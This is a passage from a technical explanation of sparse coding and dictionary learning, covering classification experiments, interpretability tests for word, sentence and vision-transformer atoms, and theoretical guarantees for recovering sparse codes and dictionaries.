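Learned dictionaries also became popular for recognising objects in images. Classifiers took an image's sparse code as input, and sparse coding consistently gave better results than K-means. This could mean that sparse coding finds better atoms, or that it makes better use of whatever atoms it has.

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated the two explanations by combining each dictionary with several encoders. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each dictionary had 1,600 atoms for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, or 108 numbers per patch. They averaged the codes over each quarter of an image and passed the averages to a linear classifier, which computes a sum of the features using learned weights.

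Some of the dictionaries needed no training. One consisted of randomly chosen patches from the photographs, rescaled to length 1, and another of random numbers. The simplest encoder took the inner product of the patch with each atom, subtracted a constant, and set negative results to zero. (It did the same for the reversed atom, to keep negative coefficients.) A ReLU autoencoder's encoder works the same way, except that its weights and offsets come from training. These are the percentages of images classified correctly in cross-validation:

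| Dictionary | Best single atom | Sparse coding with ℓ1 penalty | Inner products with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 65.8 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Randomly chosen patches | 70.1 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 68.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Dictionary learning, k = 1 | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Dictionary learning, k = 10 | 70.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Dictionary learning, ℓ1 penalty | 70.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

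The encoder mattered more than the dictionary. Replacing the single-atom encoder with the cut-off encoder added 7 to 9 percentage points for every dictionary. With the cut-off encoder, a dictionary of randomly chosen patches came within 1.3 points of the best learned dictionary and beat the atoms of the sparse autoencoder (an older type with a sigmoid instead of a ReLU). Dictionaries of random numbers did clearly worse, so the atoms still had to resemble the data.

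Methods are usually compared with each dictionary paired with its own encoder. When Coates and Ng compared them this way, ℓ1 dictionary learning scored 77.9% and dictionary learning with k = 1 scored 71.4%. The difference disappeared when both used ℓ1 sparse coding as the encoder, which the usual comparison would not have shown.

Coates and Ng found a similar pattern on two other data sets. On NORB, a set of pictures of objects against cluttered backgrounds, randomly chosen patches with sparse coding reached 95.0%, better than both the learned dictionaries and any earlier published result. On Caltech 101, with only 30 labelled images per class, randomly chosen examples and learned atoms both reached 72.6% with sparse coding. The cut-off encoder did worse, at 64.3% with the chosen examples and 67.7% with the learned atoms, which Coates and Ng attribute to the small number of labels. They also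 expect learning to matter more for small dictionaries, because 1,600 patches can cover a 108-dimensional space fairly well even without careful selection.

### Why good performance is weak evidence about the atoms

A dictionary of randomly chosen image patches classified almost as well as a learned one. Such patches aren't basic components of images, since a single patch can contain part of a wing, some sky and a shadow. High accuracy therefore can't show that each atom stands for something meaningful.

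A classifier can be accurate even when the dictionary is missing an atom, because it uses all the coefficients together. For example, suppose the data points lie at distance 1 from the origin on the horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, all with non-negative coordinates. If the dictionary has only the horizontal and vertical atoms, a linear classifier can still identify the diagonal points perfectly, because their two coefficients add up to 1.41 and those of every other point add up to 1. Adding a diagonal atom would not change the classifier's accuracy, although only a dictionary with that atom has found all three lines.

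Denoising has the same weakness when used as a test, because any dictionary that can represent patches compactly will remove noise reasonably well. Cosine patterns came within 0.41 decibels of the learned atoms, although nobody had chosen them to match the contents of a photograph.

If a learned dictionary does much better than a dictionary of randomly chosen examples when both use the same encoder, training has added something useful. The individual atoms still might not be interpretable, so interpretability needs to be tested on the atoms themselves.

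### Word and sentence vectors

Researchers in language processing began testing interpretability directly when they applied dictionary learning to word vectors. Programs such as word2vec represent each word as a dense vector whose individual entries usually have no clear meaning. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Arora and colleagues (2016) converted trained vectors into sparse codes. Arora and colleagues wanted to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. For example, the vector for "bank" might be the sum of one atom related to money and another related to rivers.

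The most common interpretability test for word vectors is word intrusion. People see five words, four of which the model groups together, and try to find the odd one out. The more often they succeed, the more interpretable the model is. This requires human judges, so *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues, 2018) introduces an automatic alternative for sentences.

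They trained a network to compress a sentence into 500 numbers and reconstruct it. K-SVD then learned 2,000 atoms from these vectors, with k between 15 and 100. For each atom, they took the ten sentences with the largest coefficients and measured how similar their words were. One of their measures uses word2vec to take related meanings into account. Its scores are negative, and values closer to zero mean greater similarity:

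| Representation | Image captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 |
| Original 500 dimensions | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| K-SVD, k = 100 | −3.08 | −1.99 |
| K-SVD, k = 20 | −2.88 | −1.91 |
| K-SVD, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.88 |

On image captions, K-SVD's atoms were more coherent than the original dimensions only when the codes were very sparse. With k = 100, they were less coherent. On film dialogue, they were never more coherent than the original dimensions. Captions describe simple scenes in similar sentences, so they are probably the easier case.

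Judging atoms by only their ten highest-ranked sentences also overstates how coherent they are. When Trifonov and colleagues instead sampled ten sentences at random from all those that used an atom, the caption score for k = 15 fell to −3.06, hardly better than random pairs. The sentences with an atom's largest coefficients may thus share a clear theme while the others that use it have little in common.

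The measure can give a clearly interpretable dimension a low score because it ignores common words. In a related model that built sparsity into the network, one dimension clearly picked out sentences beginning "there is a" but scored −3.47, worse than random pairs. The related model did better than K-SVD on film dialogue, reaching −1.76 with k = 15. This fits Trifonov and colleagues' view that features are easier to separate if the network has to use sparse codes during training.

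The sentence vectors from the film dialogue were also used for 11 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. The K-SVD codes did worse than the original vectors on all 11, at every value of k. This drop in performance doesn't prove that the atoms lack meaning, since a sparse code discards information that a task may need.

In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

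### Monitoring a landing system

More recently, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applied K-SVD to a transformer that locates the four corners of a runway in an image. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring how such a system represents its situation internally, as well as its inputs and outputs.

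The transformer divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as a vector of 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues trained 512 atoms with k = 8 on about 237,000 of these vectors, mostly from patches that mattered for the prediction. The atoms explained over 90% of the variance in a held-out batch.

Valentin and colleagues interpreted the atoms by comparing how often each was active in images from four sources with different visual styles. An atom that is active equally often in all four probably responds to something they share, such as runway markings. One that is active mainly in a single source is more likely to respond to that source's colours or rendering. They calculated how much each atom's rate of use varied between sources, relative to its average, and called the half that varied less "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". This test doesn't depend on how well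 the model performs. In the examples they show, which they curated to some extent, the contentful atoms respond to tarmac edges, threshold markings and horizon lines.

They then estimated how much the model's prediction relied on each atom, from its effect on the output layer and its average coefficient. About 82% of the total fell on contentful atoms. Frequency alone may explain part of this figure, because an atom that is active on most patches in every source can't vary much between sources and also scores higher for reliance. A second model, trained from scratch, had a similar share of 80% but a median test error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first, so the score didn't explain why the first model was more accurate.

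Valentin and colleagues also used the atoms as a warning system. They trained a simple classifier to decide from the active atoms whether a runway was in view, and allowed each atom to count only in favour of a runway. The classifier used 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them contentful. It scored an image with a runway higher than one cropped to exclude all the runway's corners 96% of the time.

This result shows that the atoms carry useful information, but randomly chosen patch vectors might too, and Valentin and colleagues did not report that comparison. They also trained the dictionary on the same runway images they used to test the classifier, which may have made the task easier. Future work could check the atoms more directly by removing individual ones to see whether the prediction changes, and by retraining the dictionary to see whether the same atoms return.

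## When is a sparse code guaranteed to be the right one?

On the three-atom dictionary, the vector (3,1) has three codes with two atoms each, and different pursuit algorithms return different ones. On other dictionaries, every sufficiently sparse code is unique and a fast algorithm is guaranteed to find it. Several conditions distinguish these cases. They assume a known dictionary and a data vector that is a combination of k atoms, possibly with noise. Learning the dictionary from data is harder and requires separate theorems.

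### Compressed sensing and neural activations

In 2006 Candès, Romberg and Tao and, independently, Donoho showed how to recover a sparse signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries, a technique called compressed sensing. Suppose a signal x has m entries, of which only k are nonzero, at unknown positions. A device records d randomly weighted sums of all the entries, rather than each entry separately. The measurements are y = Dx, where the matrix D contains the weights, so recovering x from y is a sparse coding problem.

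*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) summarises the classical result that, for some matrices with d on the order of k log(m/k) rows, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse signal of length m exactly. The number of rows needed therefore depends much less on the signal's length than on its number of nonzero entries. Making the signal a thousand times longer adds only about 7k to k log(m/k).

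If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer of a neural network does something similar. The m features of an input are the signal, only a few of them are active, and the activation vector records d weighted sums of them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) base a theory of language model representations on this analogy. They argue that if a vector represents a text well, the text's features should be recoverable from it. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, these would include being about tennis and describing an event in England. Results from compressed sensing show that such recovery is possible even when there are many more features than dimensions.

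The analogy breaks down because an engineer chooses D, whereas a network learns its directions in training. The engineer knows every entry of D and makes it random because random atoms rarely overlap much. Nobody knows what the network's directions are, and related features may end up close together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. Theorems about random measurements therefore don't automatically apply to activations, but theorems about any dictionary with a certain property do, provided someone can check that the dictionary has it.

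### Spark and uniqueness

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If k is less than half the spark, no vector can have two different codes with k atoms or fewer. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that Dx = Dx′, where x and x′ are different codes with at most k nonzero entries each.
2. Then D(x − x′) = 0, and x − x′ has at least one and at most 2k nonzero entries.
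3. The atoms that belong to these entries are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 2k.
4. This contradicts the assumption that k is less than half the spark, so x and x′ must be the same.

The limit is exact because, if some group of 2k or fewer atoms is dependent, a weighted sum of them is zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives one vector with two codes, each using at most k atoms. In the three-atom dictionary, any two atoms are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and k has to be below 1.5. Codes with one atom are therefore unique, but (3,1) has more than one code with two atoms.

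Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution reach this maximum with probability 1. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 atoms is therefore unique.

That number is much too optimistic as a practical limit. Uniqueness doesn't mean that a fast algorithm can find the code, and two different codes can still produce almost the same vector, so a little noise may make them impossible to tell apart. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard, as is sparse coding.

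### Mutual coherence

The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is easy to compute, since 4,096 atoms have only about 8.4 million pairs. If

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then every code with k atoms is unique, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit find it. Donoho and Elad proved this for basis pursuit in 2003, and Tropp for orthogonal matching pursuit in 2004.

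For orthogonal matching pursuit, the proof compares the inner products in the first step. Suppose that y is a combination of k atoms and that its largest coefficient has absolute value c. The atom with this coefficient contributes c to its own inner product with y, and each of the other k − 1 atoms can take away at most μc. The inner product is therefore at least c − (k − 1)μc. For an atom outside the support, all k active atoms contribute at most μc each, so the inner product is at most kμc. The algorithm is certain to choose a correct atom if

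1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ,

which is the condition above in another form. The new residual is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies to every later step. Since the algorithm never chooses an atom twice, it has the whole support after at most k steps.

The three-atom dictionary has μ = 0.707, so k must be below 1.21 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. This matches the result from the spark. Wang and colleagues quote a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, but it ensures only that any k atoms are linearly independent. The three-atom dictionary satisfies it with k = 2, even though (3,1) has three codes of that sparsity.

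### How low can the coherence be?

When there are more atoms than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, and the Welch bound gives the lowest coherence they could have. It follows from the matrix of inner products, G = DᵀD:

1. The diagonal of G consists of m ones, so its eigenvalues add up to m.
2. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d.
3. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of all the entries of G. The diagonal accounts for m of this, which leaves at least m²/d − m for the m(m − 1) other entries.
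4. The largest squared inner product is at least as large as the average one, so

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

For three atoms in a plane, the bound is 0.5, and three lines at 60 degrees to each other achieve it. Even then, the guarantee requires k to be below 1.5, so rearranging the three atoms would not extend it to k = 2.

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, a plausible size for a small language model, the lower bound on coherence is 0.033. The coherence condition then allows k up to 15. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) observes that the lowest possible coherence is roughly 1/√d, so the guaranteed k grows only with the square root of the dimension.

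Real dictionaries do worse than this ideal. For random atoms, Garg and colleagues prove that the coherence exceeds μ with probability at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). With 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, the coherence is therefore below about 0.21 at least half the time, low enough to guarantee k = 2. A more exact calculation puts the usual coherence near 0.19, just low enough for k = 3. Valentin and colleagues found that K-SVD produces highly coherent dictionaries by default, which weakens the guarantee further. They call coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the worst pair of atoms.

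### The restricted isometry property

The restricted isometry property (RIP) considers larger groups of atoms together. A dictionary has this property for groups of s atoms, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every code x with at most s nonzero entries. The smallest δ for which this holds is called δₛ. In an orthogonal basis, a vector and its code have the same length, so δₛ is zero. A small δₛ means that any s atoms behave almost like part of an orthogonal basis. Recovering codes with k atoms requires the property for groups of 2k, because two such codes can differ in 2k places.

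A standard theorem, which Candès published in 2008, also covers noise. Suppose that y = Dx + e, where the noise e has length at most ε. Among all codes that reconstruct y to within ε, let x̂ be the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. If δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, then

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C₀‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k + C₁ε,

where xₖ keeps the k largest entries of x and sets the others to zero. The constants depend only on δ₂ₖ. When δ₂ₖ is 0.2, for example, C₀ is about 4.2 and C₁ about 8.5. If x has at most k nonzero entries and there is no noise, both terms are zero and the recovery is exact. With noise of length 0.1, the code is off by at most 0.85.

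The first term covers codes that are only approximately sparse, which may be the more realistic case for a neural network. Many faint features can make this term large. Suppose 40 features have coefficients of 1 and 1,000 others have coefficients of 0.01. With k = 40, the first term is 4.2 × 10/√40 ≈ 6.6, while the vector of 40 large coefficients has a length of only 6.3. The theorem then guarantees nothing useful, even though the faint features make up only 0.25% of the code's squared length.

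Peng and colleagues require only the lower half of the property, which is that ‖Dx‖ ≥ γ‖x‖ for some γ > 0 and every code x with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two codes that each use k atoms give the same vector, the left side is zero for their difference, so the codes must be equal. With noise, if two such codes both reconstruct y to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/γ, whichever algorithm found them.

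On the three-atom dictionary, the code (1, 0, −1) has a squared length of 2, but the vector it produces has a squared length of only 0.59, because the horizontal and diagonal atoms partly cancel. This gives δ₂ = 0.707, which is too high for Candès's theorem to apply even when k = 1. Basis pursuit still recovers every one-atom code, so recovery can succeed when the theorem's condition fails. The lower half of the restricted isometry inequality gives γ = 0.54, which is enough on its own for uniqueness.

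### Why nobody can simply check the RIP

A direct check has to compute the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products for every group of 2k atoms. With 4,096 atoms and k = 5, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ groups. An efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The best possible γ for groups of a given size is zero exactly when some group of that size is linearly dependent, so an algorithm that computed γ for every size would also find the spark, which is NP-hard to compute.

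Coherence gives an easily computed but weak bound, δₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ. Even when μ is as low as the Welch bound permits, this bound on δₛ guarantees δ₂ₖ < 0.414 only up to k = 6, while the coherence condition itself allows k up to 15.

Engineers avoid the problem by drawing D at random, because random matrices have the RIP with high probability when d is large enough. This argument doesn't apply to a trained dictionary. Valentin and colleagues leave the RIP of transformer activations to future research.

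### Most codes instead of every code

The conditions so far protect every code with k atoms, including the least favourable ones. Basis pursuit often succeeds on codes that they don't cover. On the three-atom dictionary, whether it recovers a code with two atoms depends only on which atoms are active and on the signs of their coefficients:

| Active atoms | Same sign | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
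| Horizontal and vertical | fails | succeeds |
| Horizontal and diagonal | succeeds | fails |
| Vertical and diagonal | succeeds | fails |

For example, given (3, 1), basis pursuit returns (2, 0, √2), which is correct if the vector was generated from that code and wrong if it was generated from (3, 1, 0). Recovery is guaranteed only for k = 1, but basis pursuit still gets half of the two-atom cases right.

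Donoho and Tanner studied the same difference in large random dictionaries and found a phase transition, a sharp change from almost certain success to almost certain failure as k increases. With twice as many atoms as dimensions, basis pursuit recovers nearly all codes with k below about 0.385d and almost none above. A single dictionary can allow recovery of every code only when k is below about 0.089d. For d = 768, these limits are roughly 296 and 68 atoms.

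Bruckstein and colleagues tested a random dictionary with the same ratio in 100 dimensions. Basis pursuit recovered codes with up to 26 active atoms, although the coherence of such a dictionary almost always guarantees recovery only for k = 1. The predicted transition is at 38 atoms, but in such a small dictionary the change is gradual and failures start earlier.

### Counting the dimensions that basis pursuit needs

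Basis pursuit fails if some direction away from the true code leaves the reconstruction unchanged and doesn't raise the ℓ1 norm. The directions that don't raise the norm form a cone, and the directions that leave the reconstruction unchanged are the solutions of Dv = 0. For a random dictionary, these solutions form a random subspace of dimension m − d. As d grows, the subspace gets smaller and is less likely to contain a direction from the cone.

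*The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010), by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, measures the size of the cone by its Gaussian width, which describes how far the cone extends in random directions on average. Recovery is very likely when d is comfortably above the square of this width. For a code with k atoms, this leads to the requirement

d ≥ 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4.

With m = 4,096 and k = 40, the two terms are 370 and 50, so about 420 dimensions are enough. A layer with 768 dimensions is well above this requirement, and by the same formula it could support up to k = 85. With noise of length ε, the theory bounds the error by 2ε/c, where c grows as d rises above the requirement. In this example c is at most 0.26, so the bound is at least about eight times the noise.

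The formula is only a convenient upper bound on the size of the cone. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) recommends a closely related measure, the statistical dimension, which marks where the phase transition occurs. Calculated numerically, the transition for k = 40 is at about 246 dimensions, compared with the formula's 420. With all 768 dimensions, the transition is at about k = 180.

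### Why the answers differ so much

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the results give very different limits:

| Guarantee | Largest k |
|---|---|
| Every code is unique, random atoms | 384 |
| Basis pursuit recovers nearly all codes, random atoms (phase transition) | about 180 |
| Basis pursuit very likely recovers a given code, random atoms (simple formula) | 85 |
| Both pursuit algorithms recover every code, lowest possible coherence | 15 |
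| Both pursuit algorithms recover every code, random atoms (coherence) | 2 or 3 |

Much of the gap between the coherence results and the others comes from different ways of adding up the overlaps between atoms. Two random atoms in 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.036 in absolute value. If 40 atoms are active with coefficients of 1 or −1, their contributions to the inner product with some other atom partly cancel, and the total is typically about √40 × 0.036 = 0.23. The coherence argument instead bounds the total by 40 × 0.19 = 7.6, which is its value if all 40 overlap with that atom as much as the worst pair does and all the contributions have the same sign.

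A condition that every group of atoms must satisfy is also too strict. With k = 40, Candès's theorem requires δ₈₀ below 0.414, but the matrix of inner products of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions typically has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.75, so δ₈₀ is at least about 0.75. The theorem therefore doesn't cover k = 40, where recovery still works. The cone argument explains this recovery because it restricts only the directions that would lead basis pursuit to a wrong code.

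The guarantees also require different knowledge. Coherence can be computed from the dictionary alone, with no assumption about how the atoms were chosen, but one highly correlated pair can weaken the guarantee for the whole dictionary. If one pair among the 4,096 atoms has an inner product of 0.95, the guarantee holds only for k = 1, even though fewer than 2% of randomly chosen 40-atom supports include either atom.

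The Gaussian formula avoids this by assuming random atoms and a code chosen independently of them. A trained network may violate both assumptions. If related features tend to be active together and have similar directions, the most common codes could be among the hardest to recover. Because 768 exceeds 420, there is room for 40 active features, but this doesn't guarantee that the features of any particular network are recoverable.

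### Reading a feature with one inner product

A neuron in the next layer cannot run a pursuit algorithm. It starts from a single weighted sum of the activations, as a sparse autoencoder's encoder does, so reading features this way could need more dimensions than the figures above suggest.

Peng and colleagues build on Garg and colleagues, who separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, y = Dx. Linear accessibility means each feature j also has a probe, a vector bⱼ whose inner product with y is within some tolerance ε of the true coefficient xⱼ.

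The three-atom dictionary has the first property but only a poor version of the second. Suppose one atom is active at a time, with a coefficient between −1 and 1. Basis pursuit recovers the code exactly. An exact probe for the diagonal atom would need an inner product of 1 with that atom and 0 with the other two, which is impossible because the diagonal atom is a combination of them. The best probe is (0.414, 0.414), which gives 0.586 for the diagonal atom and 0.414 for each of the others, so the error can be as large as 0.414.

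Garg and colleagues prove that this disadvantage grows with the number of active features. Linear read-out needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions to read every feature correctly for every code with k atoms and coefficients between −1 and 1, and on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough. Basis pursuit needs only on the order of k log(m/k). In both cases the number of features, m, can grow exponentially with the dimension, so linear read-out still allows superposition when k is small.

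For the upper bound, the paper uses each atom as its own probe. The other active atoms then add an error of at most kμ, so a coherence of ε/k keeps the error within ε. With ε = 0.5 and 768 dimensions, the paper's calculation for random atoms guarantees this for k = 2. For k = 40, it requires more than 220,000 dimensions, although 4,096 would be enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction.

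The lower bound has to rule out all possible choices of atoms and probes:

1. Put the inner products of all probes and atoms into an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d.
2. A theorem by Alon says that a matrix of such low rank must have a large entry off the diagonal. The same is true within every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each subset contains a pair that interferes.
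3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are many interfering pairs. At least one probe must respond to 2k other features by more than ε/k each.
4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. Activating those k features together produces an error above ε.

The constant in this bound is unspecified, so it describes how the requirement grows with k and gives no definite limit for 768 dimensions.

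### Can a better encoder avoid the cost?

Using probes that differ from the atoms can help a lot in some cases. With only the horizontal and diagonal atoms, the probes (1,−1) and (0,√2) recover both coefficients exactly, even though the atoms have an inner product of 0.707. Garg and colleagues construct large dictionaries in which all the atoms are nearly parallel and linear read-out still works, because the atoms share a strong common component and the probes are nearly orthogonal to it. High coherence therefore doesn't prove that features are unreadable, but the k² growth remains even with the best possible probes.

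Adding an offset and an activation function such as a ReLU doesn't remove it either. If an increasing function separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, a threshold on the original inner product separates them too. Vompa concludes that standard sparse autoencoders, both ReLU and TopK, belong to the linear case. The proof by Garg and colleagues covers the ReLU version, but TopK compares the units with each other, so its cut-off varies between inputs and the theorem doesn't directly apply.

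A more important limitation is that the k² result concerns the worst case. Vompa instead fixes the set of active features and draws the atoms at random. The interference from different atoms then partly cancels, and without noise it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/p),

where p is the allowed probability that any of the m readings is off by ε or more. The requirement now grows with k instead of k². With 768 dimensions, 4,096 features, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, it allows k = 7, compared with k = 2 in the worst case.

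This is still far below the limit for basis pursuit. For k = 40, Vompa's bound requires about 4,360 dimensions, roughly ten times the 420 that are enough for basis pursuit. Vompa's simulations, with up to 40,000 trials per setting, confirm that the bound is somewhat conservative, but a closer approximation raises the limit on k at 768 dimensions only from 7 to 8.

Linear read-out looks better if occasional mistakes are allowed. Suppose 40 features are active with coefficients of 1, the atoms are random, and a feature counts as present when its inner product exceeds 0.5. On average, about 58 inactive features would pass this threshold by chance. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false positives to about 4 but also misses about 4 of the 40 active features. The resulting code would contain errors on almost every input, though it would still be useful for many purposes.

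The implications for interpretability depend on how networks read their own features. Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representations are useful because the next layer can select a feature in a single step. If networks rely on this, they have to keep interference low enough for a linear probe, and a one-pass encoder should be able to read the same features. But Vompa points out that transformers can do iterative sparse coding over several layers. A network that did so could pack features more densely than any one-pass encoder can read, though Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

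## When can the dictionary itself be recovered from data?

The guarantees for sparse codes assume that one already has the right dictionary. Researchers who say that the dictionary itself can be recovered from data may be making any of three claims:

- Uniqueness: no other dictionary reproduces the data exactly with k atoms per vector, apart from changes of order, sign and scale.
- Local optimality: no small change to the true dictionary improves the objective.
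- Efficient recovery: a particular algorithm finds the true dictionary in a reasonable time.

Even when the solution is unique, there may be no fast algorithm that can find it, and a poorly initialized algorithm can get stuck before it comes near a local optimum. All three claims also assume that a true dictionary and sparse codes generated the data, which is itself a hypothesis for neural networks.

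### Finding atoms where subspaces meet

Uniqueness again requires k to be less than half the dictionary's spark, but this is not enough. If there are m data vectors or fewer, the data vectors can serve as the atoms, and every code then has a single nonzero entry. The data must contain many different combinations of atoms to rule out such alternatives.

Suppose each data vector combines k = 2 atoms, so that it lies in the plane they span. Three vectors with the same support are enough to identify this plane, because three random vectors with different supports almost never share a plane through the origin. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 only in the line through atom 1. One can therefore find the planes first and then recover the atoms from the lines where they meet. For larger k, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces, which one has to intersect repeatedly until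 only lines remain.

Aharon and colleagues proved uniqueness along these lines in 2006. They assumed k + 1 data vectors for every possible support, with no accidental linear dependencies. They also placed conditions on the competing dictionary, including a large spark and codes that use exactly k atoms. This is a weakness, because nothing forces a learned dictionary to satisfy conditions that hold for the true one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the conditions on the competitor with a counting argument:

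1. Draw k + 1 random codes for every support. With probability 1, any k + 1 of the resulting data vectors are linearly dependent only if they all have the same support.
2. Take any competing dictionary that reproduces the data with at most k atoms per vector. The vectors that it builds from one set of k atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so any k + 1 of them are dependent and have the same true support. One competing support can therefore account for at most k + 1 vectors.
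3. Both dictionaries have the same number of possible supports, and there are k + 1 times as many data vectors. Every competing support therefore accounts for exactly k + 1 vectors, and the two dictionaries produce the same k-dimensional subspaces.
4. The same subspaces meet in the same lines, so the atoms are the same up to order, sign and scale.

Any method that reconstructs such data exactly, with at most k atoms per vector, has therefore found the true codes. The atoms may still look meaningless, so their appearance is an unreliable test of whether they are correct. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 by 16 image patches to half their size before training. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovered the familiar oriented patterns.

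### How many data vectors does uniqueness require?

The theorem requires a very large amount of data. The best-known test of K-SVD used 50 atoms with k = 3, which gives 19,600 possible supports. At four vectors per support, the theorem would require 78,400 vectors, but the test used only 1,500. The probability that any support occurred four times in that sample is about 3%. K-SVD still usually recovers at least 90% of the atoms in synthetic tests like this one.

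Drawing the supports at random, rather than arranging them in advance, requires even more vectors. Hillar and Sommer's formula gives 7.84 million for a 1% risk of failure. This is more than necessary, since about 435,000 would cover every support four times with 99% probability. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, even arranged supports with exactly k + 1 vectors each require about 10⁹⁸ vectors in total.

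These figures are sufficient but probably far from necessary. At a minimum, every atom must appear at least once, which takes about 75 random vectors in the K-SVD test. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that a number not far above this minimum is enough when the dictionary is square (m = d) and the codes are random and sparse. In that simpler setting, on the order of d log d vectors determine the dictionary uniquely. Hillar and Sommer left open how many vectors overcomplete dictionaries need, but noted that experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require.

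Uniqueness theorems also apply only to exact solutions. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 100,000 artificial vectors with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions and k = 5. They treated the dictionary as identifiable because its spark was large enough, although covering every support six times would have taken 452 million vectors. For an ordinary autoencoder, the average inner product between paired learned and true atoms was only 0.48. The reconstruction was not exact, so a uniqueness theorem would not have guaranteed a better match even with full coverage.

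### Is the true dictionary a local optimum?

If the objective only limits the number of atoms and there is no noise, the true dictionary has zero error and no change can improve it. An ℓ1 penalty can favour a different dictionary. Suppose the true atoms are horizontal and vertical, and the data consist of four copies of (0,1) and six of (1,1). The ℓ1 norms of the true codes add up to 16. Now turn the vertical atom by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, towards the horizontal one:

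| Data vector | Copies | Norm with true atoms | Norm after turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 4 | 1 | 1.11 |
| (1,1) | 6 | 2 | 1.90 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 15.85 |

The total falls, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum. The six mixed vectors pull the vertical atom towards the diagonal, and the four vertical ones are too few to hold it in place. If three of the six had been (−1,1), they would have cancelled the pull of the other three, and turning the vertical atom in either direction would have raised the total.

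A similar calculation gives a simple rule for two overlapping atoms. Suppose their inner product is c and their coefficients have random signs. To first order, turning one atom towards or away from the other cannot lower the ℓ1 norm if |c| is smaller than the fraction of the turned atom's total coefficient size that comes from vectors without the other atom. With an inner product of 0.71, this fraction has to exceed 71%.

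Gribonval and Schnass derived conditions of this kind in 2010 without assuming how the data were generated. Their result covers dictionaries that form a basis, not overcomplete ones, as Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. Dorrell derives a similar necessary condition for sparse autoencoders, whose codes are non-negative. Under this condition, two features that are never inactive at the same time are unstable if their atoms point in similar directions.

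Schnass later analysed the K-SVD objective itself, which has no ℓ1 penalty. The analysis assumes that the dictionary is a tight frame, meaning that its atoms cover all directions evenly (DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix). It also assumes that the coefficients have random signs and that their sizes fall off quickly enough. Under these assumptions, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the objective if data is unlimited, and there is a local minimum close to it if data is limited.

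The three-atom dictionary from earlier sections shows why evenness matters. Suppose each vector contains the horizontal atom with coefficient ±1 and the vertical and diagonal atoms with coefficients ±0.2, with random signs. With k = 1, K-SVD assigns all the vectors to the horizontal atom and replaces it with their main direction. The small contributions from the diagonal atom tilt this direction by about 1.2 degrees, and more data would not remove the tilt. If the three atoms were 60 degrees apart, the contributions from the other two would balance and the horizontal atom would not move.

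Spielman and colleagues point out that local results of this kind do not guarantee that any efficient algorithm recovers the dictionary.

### Why there is no general algorithm

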